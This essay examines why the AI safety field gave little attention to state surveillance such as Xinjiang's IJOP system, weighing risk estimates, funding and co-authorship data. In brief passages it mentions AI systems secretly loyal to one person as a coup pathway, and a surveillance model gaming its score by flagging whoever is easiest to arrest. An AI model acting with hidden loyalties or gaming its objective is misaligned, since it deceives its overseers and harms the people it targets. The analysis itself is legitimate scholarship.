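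Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says he is not judging whether more surveillance would be good overall, and that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He defends only the capacity to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns. He suggests starting with smaller measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and better tracking of key equipment.

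But he thinks it might be worth accepting some extra risk of totalitarianism in exchange for protection from mass destruction. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times could make totalitarianism less likely by preventing a worse one begun in a panic. He concludes that there is a real reason to strengthen surveillance, but that other reasons may outweigh it.

### Can surveillance be less intrusive?

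Like Bostrom, others in the safety field looked for an acceptable kind of surveillance. The EA Forum's entry on surveillance lists two contributions from 2018. In February, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, published "Surveil things, not people", which proposed monitoring dangerous objects instead of citizens. Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, published "The future of surveillance" in October. He was interested in how technology might let governments look for threats without learning so much about everyone else.

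Christiano's idea would work well for a weapon that requires rare materials or special machines. Bostrom similarly suggests having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service instead of selling the machines to anyone who wants one. This approach would not work for Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb, since monitoring every battery would mean monitoring every household. How much privacy people could keep would therefore depend on which dangerous technology was discovered.

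Garfinkel's approach is closer to what Bostrom calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to approve the system's operation, and each official would receive only the information needed for a particular decision. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is in practice. A government that controls all the supposedly independent parties could ignore the approval requirement. In Xinjiang, for example, the officials who reviewed IJOP's lists and the police who acted on them answered to the same Communist Party leadership.

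In his paper, Bostrom thanks Christiano and Garfinkel for their help, along with Ord, Dafoe and Shulman, who each wrote about tyranny or lock-in. These people knew each other's work, and by 2018 they were discussing surveillance as a serious option for humanity.

### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in November 2018. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards a world where individuals can easily cause mass destruction, and warns about the downsides of relying too much on governance. If Hanson is right about the trend, Bostrom's argument is much weaker, because Bostrom says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true.

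Caplan had raised a different objection ten years earlier, in a chapter of a book that Bostrom co-edited. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the excuse for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. He repeated the warning on Econlib in 2008. He would accept a small probability of totalitarianism if humanity really were doomed without drastic action, but he thought history showed that few problems were as intolerable as people believed at the time. Bostrom does not cite the chapter in his 2019 paper, though he agrees that political progress could end if a bad ideology captured a world government.

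Bostrom also quotes an objection to the standby system from Julian Sanchez, who was writing about American surveillance in 2013. Sanchez argued that even if a government used home cameras scrupulously for years, the system would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. Bostrom mainly replies that a well-designed system might resist such abuse. This does little to answer the objection, because the people most likely to abuse the system are also best placed to redesign it.

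Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked in existential risk research, asked who should make such judgements. In *Democratising Risk*, first released in 2021, they call on researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, draw on a wider range of approaches and make the field's judgements more democratic. Bostrom's argument, for example, depends on the chance of a black ball, the number of people who would use it and the risk that a standby system would fall into the wrong hands. Nobody has measured any of these, and people who fear the police more than they fear terrorists might estimate them very differently.

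In Bostrom's defence, he states his assumptions unusually clearly and reaches no final verdict. He disagrees with Cremer and Kemp more sharply over timing. He wants governments to consider building the surveillance system before the danger is obvious. He also notes that explaining the danger to the public may sometimes be too risky, in which case voters would have to approve the most intrusive surveillance in history without being told exactly why they needed it.

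### What Xinjiang could have added

Caplan wrote about a decade too early to use the detailed reports from Xinjiang, but Bostrom could have used them. Human Rights Watch had published its two main reports on IJOP by May 2019, and Bostrom's reference list includes web pages accessed as late as July 2019. Yet he never mentions Xinjiang, or even China. He also does not discuss the international trade in surveillance systems, which Feldstein mapped in September 2019, perhaps too late for Bostrom to use. His examples of existing surveillance are things like ankle tags, police body cameras and mobile phones.

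He was aware of the general problem. In a note, he observes that authoritarian regimes have an extra motive for more intrusive surveillance, which is to suppress political opposition. He also thanks Jeff Ding, a specialist in China's AI industry, for comments. Someone around him therefore probably knew what was happening in Xinjiang, although the acknowledgments don't show what they discussed.

The omission weakened the argument, because the Chinese authorities had already tried several measures that Bostrom presents as hypothetical. One milder version of his Panopticon would tag only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". Alim, the former detainee who set off alarms at a shopping mall and a waterpark, was on such a list. Bostrom also imagines frightened governments locking people up in advance on the basis of "unreliable indicators". Officials in Xinjiang had done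 much the same with IJOP's lists, and leaked documents confirming this came out in the same month as his paper.

Evidence from Xinjiang makes two of Nick Bostrom's safeguards look weaker. He wants surveillance to target acts that nearly everyone condemns, but IJOP, a police data system in Xinjiang, flagged people for using too much electricity or driving someone else's car. He also wants "freedom officers" to review each alarm before anyone acts. Officials in Xinjiang checked the people on their lists too, but seem to have cleared very few.

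Bostrom discusses false alarms in terms of what the public would tolerate. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, people would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, which is at the low end of what he considers plausible, then to stay within that ratio the software could wrongly flag no more than 1 person in 10,000 while catching practically every plotter.

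Xinjiang also supports one of Bostrom's claims. After riots and deadly attacks, the Chinese government expanded its surveillance there quickly and with few protections for the people it watched. Bostrom hopes that a project built in calmer conditions could prevent this kind of crisis response. A reader who knew the case could therefore have used it on either side of the argument.

The other writers had less need of evidence from Xinjiang, because Ord's definition applies to any dystopia that becomes permanent and the argument about lock-in concerns machines that did not yet exist. But Xinjiang could have helped them judge how a surveillance state starts and which of its tasks software can take over. The EA Forum's entry on surveillance links to an entry on China, but the readings it recommends by Christiano, Garfinkel and Bostrom are about what surveillance could become.

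### From surveillance to seizing power

In 2025 several writers turned to the broader danger that people could use AI to take or keep power over everyone else. Bostrom and Caplan had already disagreed about one version of it. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan, who discusses the paper in a footnote to his chapter, thought it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

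*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over its own country, without having to defeat the rest of the world. Past coups needed willing soldiers and officials, but a group with sufficiently capable AI might need very few. Lian identified the same reliance on people as a weakness of authoritarian AI, and it would disappear if machines could make arrests as well as monitor surveillance footage.

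*Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, draws on this report and describes several ways an AI-enabled coup could lead to totalitarian rule. These include an AI system secretly loyal to a particular person, enhanced surveillance, and successful alignment to bad values. The last is notable on a safety researcher's list of dangers because the AI does just what its operators want. The essay calls AI-enabled coups highly neglected and says they did not seem a near-term threat until very recently.

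*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that needs no coup. Governments have to listen somewhat to their citizens because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over this work, governments may have less reason to listen, even if nobody planned it. Surveillance could then make it harder for people to demand their influence back, but it wouldn't have caused the loss.

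*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock et al., 2025) examines risks in individual decisions by officials, in the structure of government bodies and in democracy as a whole. These subjects are closer to the everyday work of a state, and to what Feldstein and Human Rights Watch had been writing about, than Bostrom's urn metaphor was. The paper argues for preserving a "narrow corridor" of liberty, an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom lasts only while state and society are each strong enough to check the other. Its proposals include technical safeguards and institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight of machines.

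One small survey suggests that priorities were changing too. Sixteen people who attended a February summit on existential security ranked nine problems by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned AI that seeks power came second, and biological risks came fifth. The organiser warned that the sample was tiny and that the respondents were probably not typical.

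The survey's organiser guessed that, despite the ranking, effective altruists and the safety field put between ten and a hundred times as much money and staff into AI safety as into work on extreme concentration of power. The ranking is also weak evidence of concern about surveillance, because a respondent could put concentration of power first while thinking mainly about coups or AI companies, and hardly at all about the police.

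## Was surveillance left out by choice?

By 2018 several people in the safety field had discussed surveillance as something humanity might need or ought to fear. Colleagues who kept it out of their own work may therefore have had reasons. One can put the case for this as an argument with four premises:

1. Other risks from AI are larger.
2. Human-rights groups already work on surveillance.
3. The safety field can do little about it.
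4. The field's skills do more good elsewhere.

If all four premises are true, someone who read about Xinjiang in 2018 and went back to working on alignment made a sensible decision. The premises appear separately in career advice, forum discussions and introductions for newcomers, and perhaps few people ever held all of them at once. They mostly follow the effective altruist tests of scale, neglectedness and tractability, plus the question of what the field's members are good at. Effective altruists multiply the scores on the three tests, so an unlikely disaster can still deserve attention if it is easy to prevent or if nobody else is trying to prevent it.

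### Are the other risks larger?

In a 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare estimated the risk of stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever. He multiplied three probabilities to get a rough figure for the next century or so.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Future technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible to entrench a regime | 25% |
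| A leader or group tries to use it for that | 25% |
| They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | 5% |
| All three | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |

The exact product is 0.3125 percent, or 1 in 320. Caplan's 5 percent over a thousand years is about 0.5 percent per century if spread evenly, so the two guesses are fairly close.

Clare thinks permanent tyranny could be as bad as extinction or worse. The only reason he gives for not ranking it among the very most important problems is that it seems less likely than some other catastrophes. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10 percent would consider that danger about thirty times as large as the danger of permanent tyranny, which is a good reason to work on misalignment first.

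But small disagreements change the estimate a lot. Clare says he is unsure about all his numbers and invites readers to try their own. If the chance of success is 20 percent instead of 5, and nothing else changes, the result is:

25% × 25% × 20% = 1.25%, or 1 in 80

If the chance of success is 1 percent, the risk falls to 1 in 1,600. Clare's estimate changed even more than that. In an earlier version of the profile, he gave a 10 percent chance that AI would give somebody a decisive edge, a 3 percent chance that a totalitarian state would get it first (or that the first state to get it would become totalitarian), and a 1 percent chance that the state could then entrench itself forever. Together, these put the risk at about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours revised the article after feedback from readers, and the current figure is about a hundred times higher. The estimate is too uncertain to determine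 how a whole field should spend its time, but it shows roughly how one careful person thought about the question.

David Althaus, who has co-written work on long-term risks from malevolent actors, was responding to the earlier figure, but his main objection applies to both. He agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of humanity's future, but argued that it could do enormous harm with part of it. He estimated that autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the world's economic output, and thought they might keep about that share of the future, depending on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in war. He thought there was perhaps more than a 1 percent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would hold a significant share and cause astronomical suffering. He added that this matters most to people whose priority is preventing suffering.

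Clare had assumed that most countries would have a strong incentive to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus doubted this too, because autocracies often cooperate, as Nazi Germany, Italy and Japan did. Another reader replied that today's autocracies share no ideology, so their alliance would probably dissolve once it stopped being useful. Althaus answered that hatred of Western democracy might hold it together.

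Clare's text supports Althaus better than Clare's calculation does. In the text, he discusses a totalitarian government that entrenches itself permanently in one powerful country, and thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But the last factor in his calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a government needs to rule the world but may not need to stay in power at home.

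None of these figures measures harm to people under government surveillance today. Clare's result would be the same if there had never been camps in Xinjiang, and a government that watched its whole population for fifty years and then fell would add nothing to it. The calculation also covers every technology that might help a dictator, including autonomous weapons and lie detectors, so it is not an estimate for surveillance alone.

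Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) describes a harm that the calculation leaves out. AI systems could soon detect every minor offence, such as littering or jaywalking, add it to the person's government record and alert the authorities immediately. This could happen without anyone conquering the world, and in a country with regular elections.

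A longtermist can reply that the harm today is small by comparison. A 0.3 percent chance that 8 billion people will live under permanent tyranny works out to an expected 24 million victims in one generation alone, whereas China is thought to have detained about a million people in Xinjiang. Anyone who rejects expected-value reasoning has little reason to accept this claim about scale. But a longtermist who uses it to give present-day surveillance a lower priority also has a reason to worry about permanent tyranny, even if misalignment is a higher priority.

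### Were others already working on it?

Human Rights Watch, Citizen Lab and IPVM were all investigating surveillance by 2019, but few people seem to have been studying whether tyranny could become permanent. In September 2022 80,000 Hours published an earlier profile of this risk, which it called stable totalitarianism. Benjamin Hilton wrote in it that the organisation knew of nobody investigating the possibility full-time. Two years later Clare still knew of nobody whose work focused entirely on it.

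He also estimated that think tanks and research institutes were spending between $10 million and $100 million a year on related work, such as protecting democratic institutions. He considered counting part of NATO's military spending, since other countries would want to stop a totalitarian superpower, but was unsure how much of it was relevant. Applying the neglectedness test to these figures gives the percentages below, which depend heavily on how broadly the problem is defined.

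| What counts as work on the problem | Existing effort | Increase from an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Work only on stable totalitarianism | Nobody known | Too large to express as a percentage |
| Protecting democracy and human rights | $10 million to $100 million a year | 1% to 10% |
| All NATO military spending | Almost $1.2 trillion in 2023 | Less than 0.0001% |

Clare calls the problem highly neglected. He thinks hardly any existing institutions are paying attention to the developments that would be worst, such as a technological breakthrough that makes conquest practical again and lets the conqueror stay in power.

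The argument's premise about scale is most convincing for a permanent world dictatorship, which is unlikely, while its premise about neglectedness is most convincing for ordinary surveillance, which human-rights groups were already investigating. Someone who combines the low probability of permanent tyranny with the number of people working on police cameras is therefore mixing up two problems.

The argument can still work if one makes it separately for ordinary surveillance and for permanent tyranny. For ordinary surveillance, a longtermist can say that the harm is limited and that competent people are already working on it. Hardly anyone was working on permanent tyranny, so the reason for leaving it alone would have to be that it was too unlikely or too hard to prevent. Under the usual test, neglect is a reason to enter a field. If neglectedness had mattered most to safety researchers,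 some of them should have moved into this one between 2022 and 2024.

Even if human-rights groups lacked technical expertise, a donor could have paid for more outside help without asking any alignment researcher to change jobs. Human Rights Watch, for example, had to hire the security company Cure53 to take apart the police app from Xinjiang.

### Could the field have done anything?

Clare is doubtful about this. War, resistance movements and the deaths of dictators brought down past totalitarian regimes, and he points out that most of his readers can't influence any of these and would run serious risks if they tried. This is even more obvious for Xinjiang, where a machine learning researcher in Oxford or California had no influence over the police.

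He does suggest four kinds of useful work, though he's unsure about some of them: AI governance, research on the dangers of global institutions, technologies that protect individuals, and support for democratic institutions. He says his short list of protective technologies reflects his uncertainty, and several of them could help the wrong people. Encryption can hide a criminal's messages as well as a dissident's, and good cybersecurity could help a totalitarian state stop other countries from disrupting its dangerous AI projects.

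Althaus was more optimistic. His suggestions included financial rules that make it harder for autocrats to launder money, investigative journalism about corruption, and export controls that limit autocracies' access to AI. He thought it was no harder to have a useful career in this area than in AI risk, and for some people a lot easier, because good work on AI policy often requires understanding both politics and machine learning. He conceded that this area was arguably more crowded than AI risk.

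Technical researchers have also looked for ways to work on surveillance. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, argue that face recognition networks, software that removes social media posts and crime prediction systems share several politically important features, including mass data collection and models whose reasoning is hard to inspect. If they are right, a remedy designed for one kind of system might also work on others.

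A remedy still needs someone willing to use it. The police in Xinjiang wouldn't, but a city council like Amsterdam's, which dropped its own welfare fraud software, might. According to Feldstein's index, about half of advanced democracies were using AI surveillance by 2019, and their laws and courts gave outsiders some chance of changing how they used it. So the premise about tractability is quite strong for Xinjiang but much weaker for many of the other places that bought these systems.

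The question-and-answer page *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* mentions another possible source of influence, which is that Western companies controlled access to the most advanced AI models as of early 2024. They could refuse uses they disapproved of, and they risked a public backlash if they helped totalitarian governments. The page warns that this could change as powerful models become available to more people. This influence also didn't extend to the cameras and face recognition software that Chinese companies were selling to the Chinese police.

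### Were the field's skills better used elsewhere?

The safety field specialises in alignment, which does nothing to stop an operator who intends repression. Suppose a secret police force wants software to find the people organising a protest. A badly aligned system might learn to flag whoever is easiest to arrest, because that raises its score. A well aligned system would find the organisers, which would spare some bystanders from harassment but make the system much more useful to the police.

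tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. An authoritarian ruler who learns what a research organisation is about to build will want to control it, and he has an army and a police force to help him. If the researchers have solved the rest of the alignment problem, he can then direct the machine to increase his own power.

This partly supports the premise, because if alignment doesn't protect people from their own government, alignment researchers have no special ability to protect them. But it also makes the two subjects harder to separate, since people whose work could end up serving a dictator have a reason to care who gets it. One reply is that alignment is so difficult that humanity would be lucky if a very advanced AI followed anybody's values, so it is premature to worry about whose values it follows. That reply works for future superintelligence,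 but not for the systems in Xinjiang, which already did what their operators wanted well enough to cause harm.

Other parts of machine learning were more closely connected to surveillance. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traced what became of research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Nature published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, and Nature Asia's summary (2025) gives the same main figures as the 2023 version.

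Kalluri and her colleagues studied over 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the most influential in the field, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers. They searched the patents for words that suggest surveillance, such as those for human bodies, body parts or the places where people live and work. They also read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely.

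- The number of papers that surveillance patents cited rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.
- Among papers that any patent cited, the share cited by surveillance patents rose from 50 percent to 79 percent.
- In the sample they read closely, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people.
- For 74 percent of institutions with at least ten patented papers, most of those papers led to surveillance patents.

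Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT were the three institutions whose research contributed most, according to Trinity College Dublin, where the co-author Abeba Birhane works. The United States was the top country, followed by China. The wording of the papers often made the connection hard to see. Some researchers wrote about detecting "objects" and mentioned only in passing, or in the small print of a figure, that the objects included people.

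The percentages depend on a very broad definition of surveillance, which includes gathering or attending to almost any data that can be linked to other people. A patent for a driverless car that detects pedestrians might well count. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*. It looked for papers on tasks such as face recognition and crowd counting, and found that they made up less than 10 percent of English-language computer vision research from 2015 to 2019.

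The two results are compatible. CSET counted papers by topic, as a share of all computer vision papers. Kalluri and colleagues looked only at papers that patents had cited, and counted how inventors later used them. CSET also found that the most common tasks were general-purpose ones that could improve many applications. So it seems likely that most vision researchers were not working on surveillance but a lot of their work was useful for it.

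That is a good answer to anyone who thinks machine learning researchers have nothing to do with surveillance, but a weaker one to the claim that safety researchers' skills do more good elsewhere, because few safety researchers work on computer vision. Birhane recommends that vision researchers take actions such as refusing to take part, protesting together and cancelling surveillance projects, which require some courage but no knowledge of alignment.

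Money from the safety field reached this research, at least indirectly. Kalluri thanks Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main donors, for an AI fellowship that partly supported her. The fellowship doesn't show that Open Philanthropy chose surveillance as a topic, but Open Philanthropy did not require its fellows to work only on existential risk.

### What researchers said about their priorities

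Some of the best evidence that surveillance was left out deliberately comes from a short forum comment. In 2023, the year after the protests against China's zero-covid policy, a Chinese machine learning practitioner active among dissidents abroad asked a question on the EA Forum. The questioner feared that alignment research would help totalitarian governments build an AI that shared the rulers' values and left citizens less and less able to resist.

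Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied that he found this very scary and thought this kind of risk was "at least 10% as important as the AI takeover risks" he worked on. He took the danger seriously but worked on something else, as one would expect of someone who had made a choice.

His remark is about AI-enabled totalitarianism as a whole, and surveillance is only one part of that. He gave 10 percent as a minimum, without a calculation or a reason. If the two outcomes are equally bad, anyone who accepts that minimum and puts the chance of an AI takeover above about 3 percent should think Clare's current estimate of 0.3 percent is too low.

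The organiser of the existential security survey guessed that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much effort as extreme concentration of power. A ratio of 10 to 1 would roughly match Shlegeris's minimum of a tenth. At 100 to 1, concentration of power's share would be far too small, unless extra effort on totalitarianism would achieve much less than extra effort on AI safety.

Others who answered the question gave different reasons for being less worried. One expected most futures in which humans survive to turn out fairly well, because totalitarian governments often liberalise over decades or centuries. Another thought that an AI under a government's control would probably raise the average citizen's quality of life so much that the lack of freedom would matter less. The questioner objected that this assumes the rulers' interests match the people's. These answers are informal, but they show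 people thinking about the danger before deciding how much it mattered.

*Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* quotes Shlegeris's remark and says that several prominent researchers who mainly work on misalignment see surveillance as one of the most salient risks from near-term AI. Its examples don't quite fit that claim. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about language models as tools of persuasion, and Richard Ngo wrote about how handing control to AI makes it easier to consolidate power. As the page summarises them, none of the researchers discusses a surveillance system that was already in use.

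The page's reply that preventing misuse is not enough is a good reason to work on alignment, but it does not excuse ignoring surveillance if humanity needs to solve both problems.

The same website is more direct about why it doesn't focus on other topics. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, which collects several of its answers, says the site doesn't concentrate on unemployment because a machine capable of taking our jobs might also be capable of killing us all. On biased AI, it says the site chooses to focus on existential risk because the dangers of superintelligence seem imminent and of the greatest importance. The answer on surveillance gives no such explanation, perhaps because it concedes that surveillance might help to create a stable global totalitarian state. That would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, so the site could not dismiss surveillance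 as a non-existential risk.

Not everyone made a considered choice to leave surveillance out. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a post about an interview with the technologist Vitalik Buterin, says its author had not thought about centralised power before because it "didn't seem relevant to AGI risk". The author had therefore ruled out the danger as off-topic without estimating its size, but now thinks it is highly relevant.

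### When did people give these reasons?

The table gives dates for the written reasons behind each premise.

| Reason | Where it appears | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Other risks are larger | Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer | 2008 |
| | Shlegeris rates AI-enabled totalitarianism at 10 percent or more of takeover risk | 2023 |
| | 80,000 Hours estimates the risk at about 1 in 330 | 2024 |
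| Others already work on it | *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* mentions AI ethics groups and civil liberties organisations | About 2024 |
| | 80,000 Hours estimates related spending | 2024 |
| Little can be done | 80,000 Hours doubts that the problem is very solvable | 2024 |
| Skills are better used elsewhere | Amodei and colleagues limit their agenda to accidents, while supporting other work | 2016 |
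| | *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* stresses misalignment | About 2024 |

The two oldest entries came before the detailed reports from Xinjiang, so neither can be a response to them. Caplan was not part of the safety field, and he was writing about how long regimes last. Amodei and colleagues were limiting the scope of one paper, and they did not claim that their skills would be wasted on surveillance. The 2020 ARCHES agenda could have taken account of the reports, but it set aside non-existential issues as a group and gave no separate reason for leaving out surveillance.

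Except for Caplan's, every reason in the table that specifically concerns surveillance or AI-enabled totalitarianism dates from 2023 or later. Hilton's profile is slightly older, but his remark that nobody was working on the problem full-time is a reason to start working on it. When the profile came out, more than four years had passed since Human Rights Watch first described IJOP in English, and outsiders had been criticising the safety field's narrow interest in society for at least a year.

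The later reasons may still be sincere. The general method of ranking problems predates them, and people seldom write down why they are not working on something. Clare wrote his profile partly to persuade readers to work on the problem, so it would be a strange excuse for neglect. *Why Orwell would hate AI* explains that 80,000 Hours lists stable totalitarianism among the world's most pressing problems even though it considers the risk low. The website for newcomers is a less reliable guide to motives, because its reasons were replies to people who thought the field had its priorities wrong.

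The written reasons are therefore good evidence that some people were making a deliberate choice by 2023 or 2024. For 2017 to 2021, when most of the reporting on Xinjiang came out, they show only that such a choice was possible. A researcher who privately weighed the same considerations in 2018 might have left no more record of it than one who never thought about surveillance at all.

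## Was the field blind to it?

People don't usually write about problems they never noticed, so blindness is hard to prove directly. The post about Vitalik Buterin's interview is a rare exception, because its author had dismissed centralised power as irrelevant. The case for blindness rests mostly on whom people in the safety field worked with, who paid them, what they had studied and where they lived. If these things kept them away from people who knew about surveillance, they could easily have missed the problem.

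### Two groups that seldom write papers together

AI ethics researchers were already studying police cameras and crime prediction software, so a safety researcher who worked with them would probably have heard about it. To find out how often the two groups worked together, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard papers that were really about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper got a score:

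safety score = safety terms matched ÷ all safety and ethics terms matched

A paper that scores 1 is purely about safety, one that scores 0 is purely about ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". Only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed. Each author also got a score, calculated the same way from all their papers.

The main result concerns homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. Of the links between people who had written a paper together, 83.1 percent joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, rather than one of each.

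The figures for each group alone were lower, at 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, because a link between the groups counts against both of them but only once in the total. Based on these figures, about half of the links would have stayed within one group if researchers had chosen co-authors regardless of group. The overall figure of 83.1 percent should therefore be compared with about 50 percent, which still shows a real separation.

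It is less clear whom the figure describes. Roytburg and Miller say that the links within each group join people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But under their scoring, two such people from opposite groups could never write a paper together, because it would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics. The calculation must therefore have assigned many authors with mixed scores to one side or the other. Of the 4,564 core researchers, those with at least two papers, 51 percent had mixed scores, meaning they had used terms from both lists. Some of this overlap means little, since "transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list.

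Other measures gave weaker evidence of separation. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random. But they connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, who were therefore slightly less likely to be linked this way to each other than to safety researchers. Connections between the groups depended only a little more on a few authors than they did with random labels. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the groups, compared with almost 53 percent under random labels.

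A more basic problem is that the study can't show how many safety researchers wrote about surveillance, because its ethics terms include "facial recognition", "surveillance technology" and "predictive policing". A safety researcher who wrote about police cameras would have counted as partly an ethics researcher. The study's lists of terms do show that people thought of surveillance as an ethics subject. Two graduate researchers, one with expertise in each field, reviewed the lists before they were used.

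The safety terms also include robustness and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), so many of the "safety" authors may not have been particularly concerned about extinction. The network leaves out the 78 percent of authors with only one paper, and the study leaves out forum posts and unreviewed papers, where much of the safety field's discussion took place. The study also begins in 2020, after the main reports on IJOP.

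Most importantly, co-authorship measures who worked together, which doesn't show what they knew. A safety researcher could read about surveillance in Xinjiang in the New York Times without writing a paper with someone in AI ethics. The separation between the two fields does make it less likely that a colleague would have told them why it mattered.

### Money and training

A few donors had more influence over the field's priorities than any conference did. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe how Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and quickly became the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023. It paid for research institutes, fellowships, conferences and the training of young researchers. Campos and Schiff think it is hard to overstate how much this money let Open Philanthropy act on its own strategic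 preferences.

Relying on one funder is riskier in this field than in most. An environmental charity can measure water quality or count wildlife, and change its plans if the numbers get worse. Nobody can count the extinctions that a grant has prevented, so grantmakers have to rely on their own theories about what might go wrong. If they gave too little thought to governments, they would never discover the mistake from the results of their grants.

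But a well-informed funder could have made the same grants. Since effective altruists favour neglected problems, a donor who knew about Human Rights Watch's work on Xinjiang might have spent the money elsewhere. We can't tell from the pattern of funding alone whether this happened.

The field's academic background may have mattered more. Its earliest institutions, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem. Campos and Schiff contrast this with climate change and animal welfare, which campaigners presented early on as social problems. If progress depends on mathematics and computer science, a human-rights lawyer or a specialist on Xinjiang appears to have little to contribute, so nobody thinks to invite them.

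Campos and Schiff suggest that the field's friendships with people at AI companies may have discouraged it from funding work those companies would consider hostile. That wouldn't explain much about why the field paid little attention to Xinjiang, where the main suppliers were Chinese companies such as Hikvision and Dahua. The field had one closer connection to the surveillance business through Peter Thiel, an important early donor to MIRI and the first investor in DeepMind. He also co-founded Palantir, one of the leading American suppliers in Feldstein's index, so at least one of the field's early funders knew a great deal about state surveillance. This doesn't show that he influenced MIRI's choice of problems, and MIRI's agenda left out every other existing use of AI too.

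### Distraction or a faulty method?

Timnit Gebru is among the safety field's best-known critics. According to Campos and Schiff, Google pushed her to resign after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. She later founded an institute that researches the harms of AI. In 2023, she and other ethics researchers criticised a call from the safety field to pause AI development, because the call emphasised extinction.

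Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the claim that the safety field's concern with unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from people AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. They cite an essay by Gebru in Wired as an example.

This is an accusation of bad priorities more than of ignorance, and it could be as true of a field that knew everything about IJOP. It also assumes that the resources would otherwise have gone to the people already being harmed. That is doubtful for money, because a donor who lost interest in superintelligence might have given to global health instead. The assumption is more plausible for attention, because legislators have limited time.

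In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed someone in the office of Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) treat this as proof of direct influence. The placement does prove access, but it doesn't show that surveillance would have received more attention without it.

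One reply, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument", is that ethics researchers often ask for things like justice or inclusion without saying what an engineer should build. This is partly right about surveillance, because refusing to sell cameras to the police is not a machine learning problem. But some surveillance problems are more concrete, such as detecting abuse of a camera database like Flock Safety's.

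Loi and colleagues, who wrote their paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, come closer to a charge of blindness. They argue that the calculations longtermists use to rank risks make them underestimate some dangers, and they give this chain of events as an example:

abuses of human rights → weaker democracy → less cooperation → failure to deal with existential threats

They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI. They think it gets far less attention because researchers favour routes that are shorter and easier to model, and they call this a "methodological blind spot".

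A long chain should count for somewhat less. If each of the three arrows has a 30 percent chance, the whole chain has a 2.7 percent chance (30% × 30% × 30%). Researchers are biased only when they leave the chain out because they cannot estimate its steps, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that only empirical research could establish how common such biases are.

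Caplan and Clare both put numbers on permanent tyranny, so the method can be applied to politics. But they treat the tyranny itself as the catastrophe. Loi and colleagues worry about something less dramatic, a society whose institutions have become too weak to deal with other dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, which linked surveillance only to a stable repressive regime, is an example of the gap Loi and colleagues describe.

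Their other objections have little to do with blindness. They believe that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights, and anyone who agrees doesn't need the chain. They also suspect that AI companies like longtermism because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their profits. A company could lose customers by limiting sales to the police, but it doesn't lose any by researching superintelligence. Even so, a few large AI companies had announced limits on selling surveillance technology.

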